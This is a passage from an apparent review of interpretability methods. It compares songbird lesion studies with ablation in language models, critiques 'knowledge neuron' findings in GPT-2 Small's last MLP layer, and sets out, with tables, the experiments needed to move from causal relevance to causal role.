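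### Songbirds and sudden silence

Biologists have seen an ablation mislead in the opposite direction. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) injected five zebra finches with a drug that temporarily silenced Nif, a brain region that sends signals to HVC, which controls the timing of song. The birds still sang, but their songs became variable and unstructured, like the first attempts of young birds. This result makes Nif look essential to the song.

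In five other birds, the researchers destroyed Nif permanently. These birds did not sing for a day, but when they started again on the second day, their songs were close to normal. Practice cannot explain the recovery, because they had not sung in between.

In birds that lost Nif on one side of the brain, recordings from HVC showed that activity there dropped sharply at once and that its pattern during song changed. Both recovered over the next few days, along with the song. This suggests that HVC could produce the song without Nif but was disrupted by suddenly losing Nif's input. Otchy and colleagues call a region like Nif "permissive" for the behaviour, because other regions need its activity to work normally. An "instructive" region supplies information or computation that the behaviour needs and cannot get elsewhere.

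Animals can recover from a lesion even when the damaged region played more than a permissive role. *Methods matter*, a guide to lesion methods, describes two areas that can each trigger rapid eye movements. Animals that lose only one area recover, but those that lose both have lasting difficulties, so either area alone is apparently enough for recovery.

Ablating part of a language model is more like injecting the drug than making the permanent lesion, because the rest of the model has no time to adjust. The effect can therefore be too large as well as too small. The neurons that Qin and colleagues silenced may be permissive in this sense. Researchers could check this by holding the neurons at a fixed value instead of silencing them.

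### A last layer that adjusts answers

A part of a model can also influence factual answers without storing facts. In 2022, Dai and colleagues calculated how strongly an answer responded to each neuron and reported "knowledge neurons" that seemed to hold particular facts. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) applied the same method to the MLP in the last of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers.

Many of the same neurons appeared for nearly all of 20 prompts, whether the answer was "Paris" or "Jupiter". If the neurons stored facts, different facts should depend on different neurons. On average, 7.3 of the top 20 neurons for a prompt belonged to a group of 27 that Balogh had already identified as having general functions, such as promoting common words or suppressing unlikely candidates, compared with about 0.2 expected by chance. Setting the top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the right answer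 by 8 percentage points on average, whereas losing stored facts should have lowered it.

Balogh also checked whether the layer's other 3,000 or so neurons contained the answers in combination. Their summed output put the right word among the ten most likely for only 18 of 160 factual prompts. Most of those 18 were phrases with few plausible endings, such as "300,000 km per second". For the capital of France, "Paris" ranked 6,092nd. Balogh concludes that this MLP "routes" rather than retrieves, meaning it strengthens or weakens answers that attention has already brought in.

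The evidence that this layer does not store facts is good. It also fits McGrath and colleagues' finding that late MLPs often suppress the leading answer, since removing one that does so would make that answer more likely. But Balogh goes too far in suggesting that ROME edits routing decisions rather than facts. ROME usually edits early or middle layers, and Balogh accepts earlier evidence that MLPs in the middle of a model promote correct answers. The experiment covers only one layer of a very small model, and Balogh predicts a similar arrangement in the last layer of larger models but did not test this.

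Besides storing a fact or adjusting an answer, a neuron might give the model access to facts stored elsewhere. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) looks for neurons tied to one person or place across many different questions, and tests whether they play this role for facts about that subject. Such a neuron could give access to everything the model has stored about Obama without containing the name of his birthplace. Silencing it would spoil the model's answer about where he was born, just as erasing the fact would.

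### From causal relevance to causal role

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe the general problem as a gap between causal relevance and causal role. An ablation can show that part of a model matters to an answer, but several accounts of what that part does may predict the same effect. They cite self-repair and the songbirds as examples. The table summarizes the evidence they ask for at each step from a readable signal to a mechanism.

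| Conclusion | Experiment needed |
|---|---|
| The model uses some information as well as containing it | Remove or change the information and check whether later activity or the answer changes as expected |
| A part has a particular role | State what the part does, predict what an intervention should change and what it should leave alone, then test the predictions |
| Several parts form a mechanism | Disturb particular parts and paths, and measure the quantities that should depend on them |
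| The mechanism is general | Look for it under other conditions, such as new tasks, training runs and sizes of model |

They add that researchers should always check how far a result depends on how they measured it, and should treat the choice of unit, such as a neuron or a layer, as a hypothesis. The shifting layers in *KnowledgeDebugger* suggest that a single layer may be the wrong unit for a fact. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that models can process the same information in many places, so a part with a strong effect may be only a small piece of the mechanism.

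Hu and colleagues propose principles rather than new experiments, and most of the individual warnings are familiar. Their most useful demand is that researchers commit themselves to a role before they intervene. For an MLP that affects the answer "Seattle", three of the roles discussed above make different predictions:

| Supposed role | Set its output to zero | Set it to its average | Copy it from an Eiffel Tower prompt |
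|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls facts about the subject | "Seattle" less likely | "Seattle" less likely | "Paris" more likely |
| Supplies something every answer needs | Every answer fails | Little change | Little change |
| Holds back the leading answer | "Seattle" more likely | "Seattle" more likely | "Seattle" more likely, "Paris" less likely |

If the researchers test only the Space Needle, setting the output to zero makes "Seattle" less likely in both of the first two roles, so it cannot distinguish them. The researchers can distinguish them by copying in the output from another prompt instead. Self-repair could still hide a drop in the probability of "Seattle", so they would also need to record whether the contributions of later layers changed.
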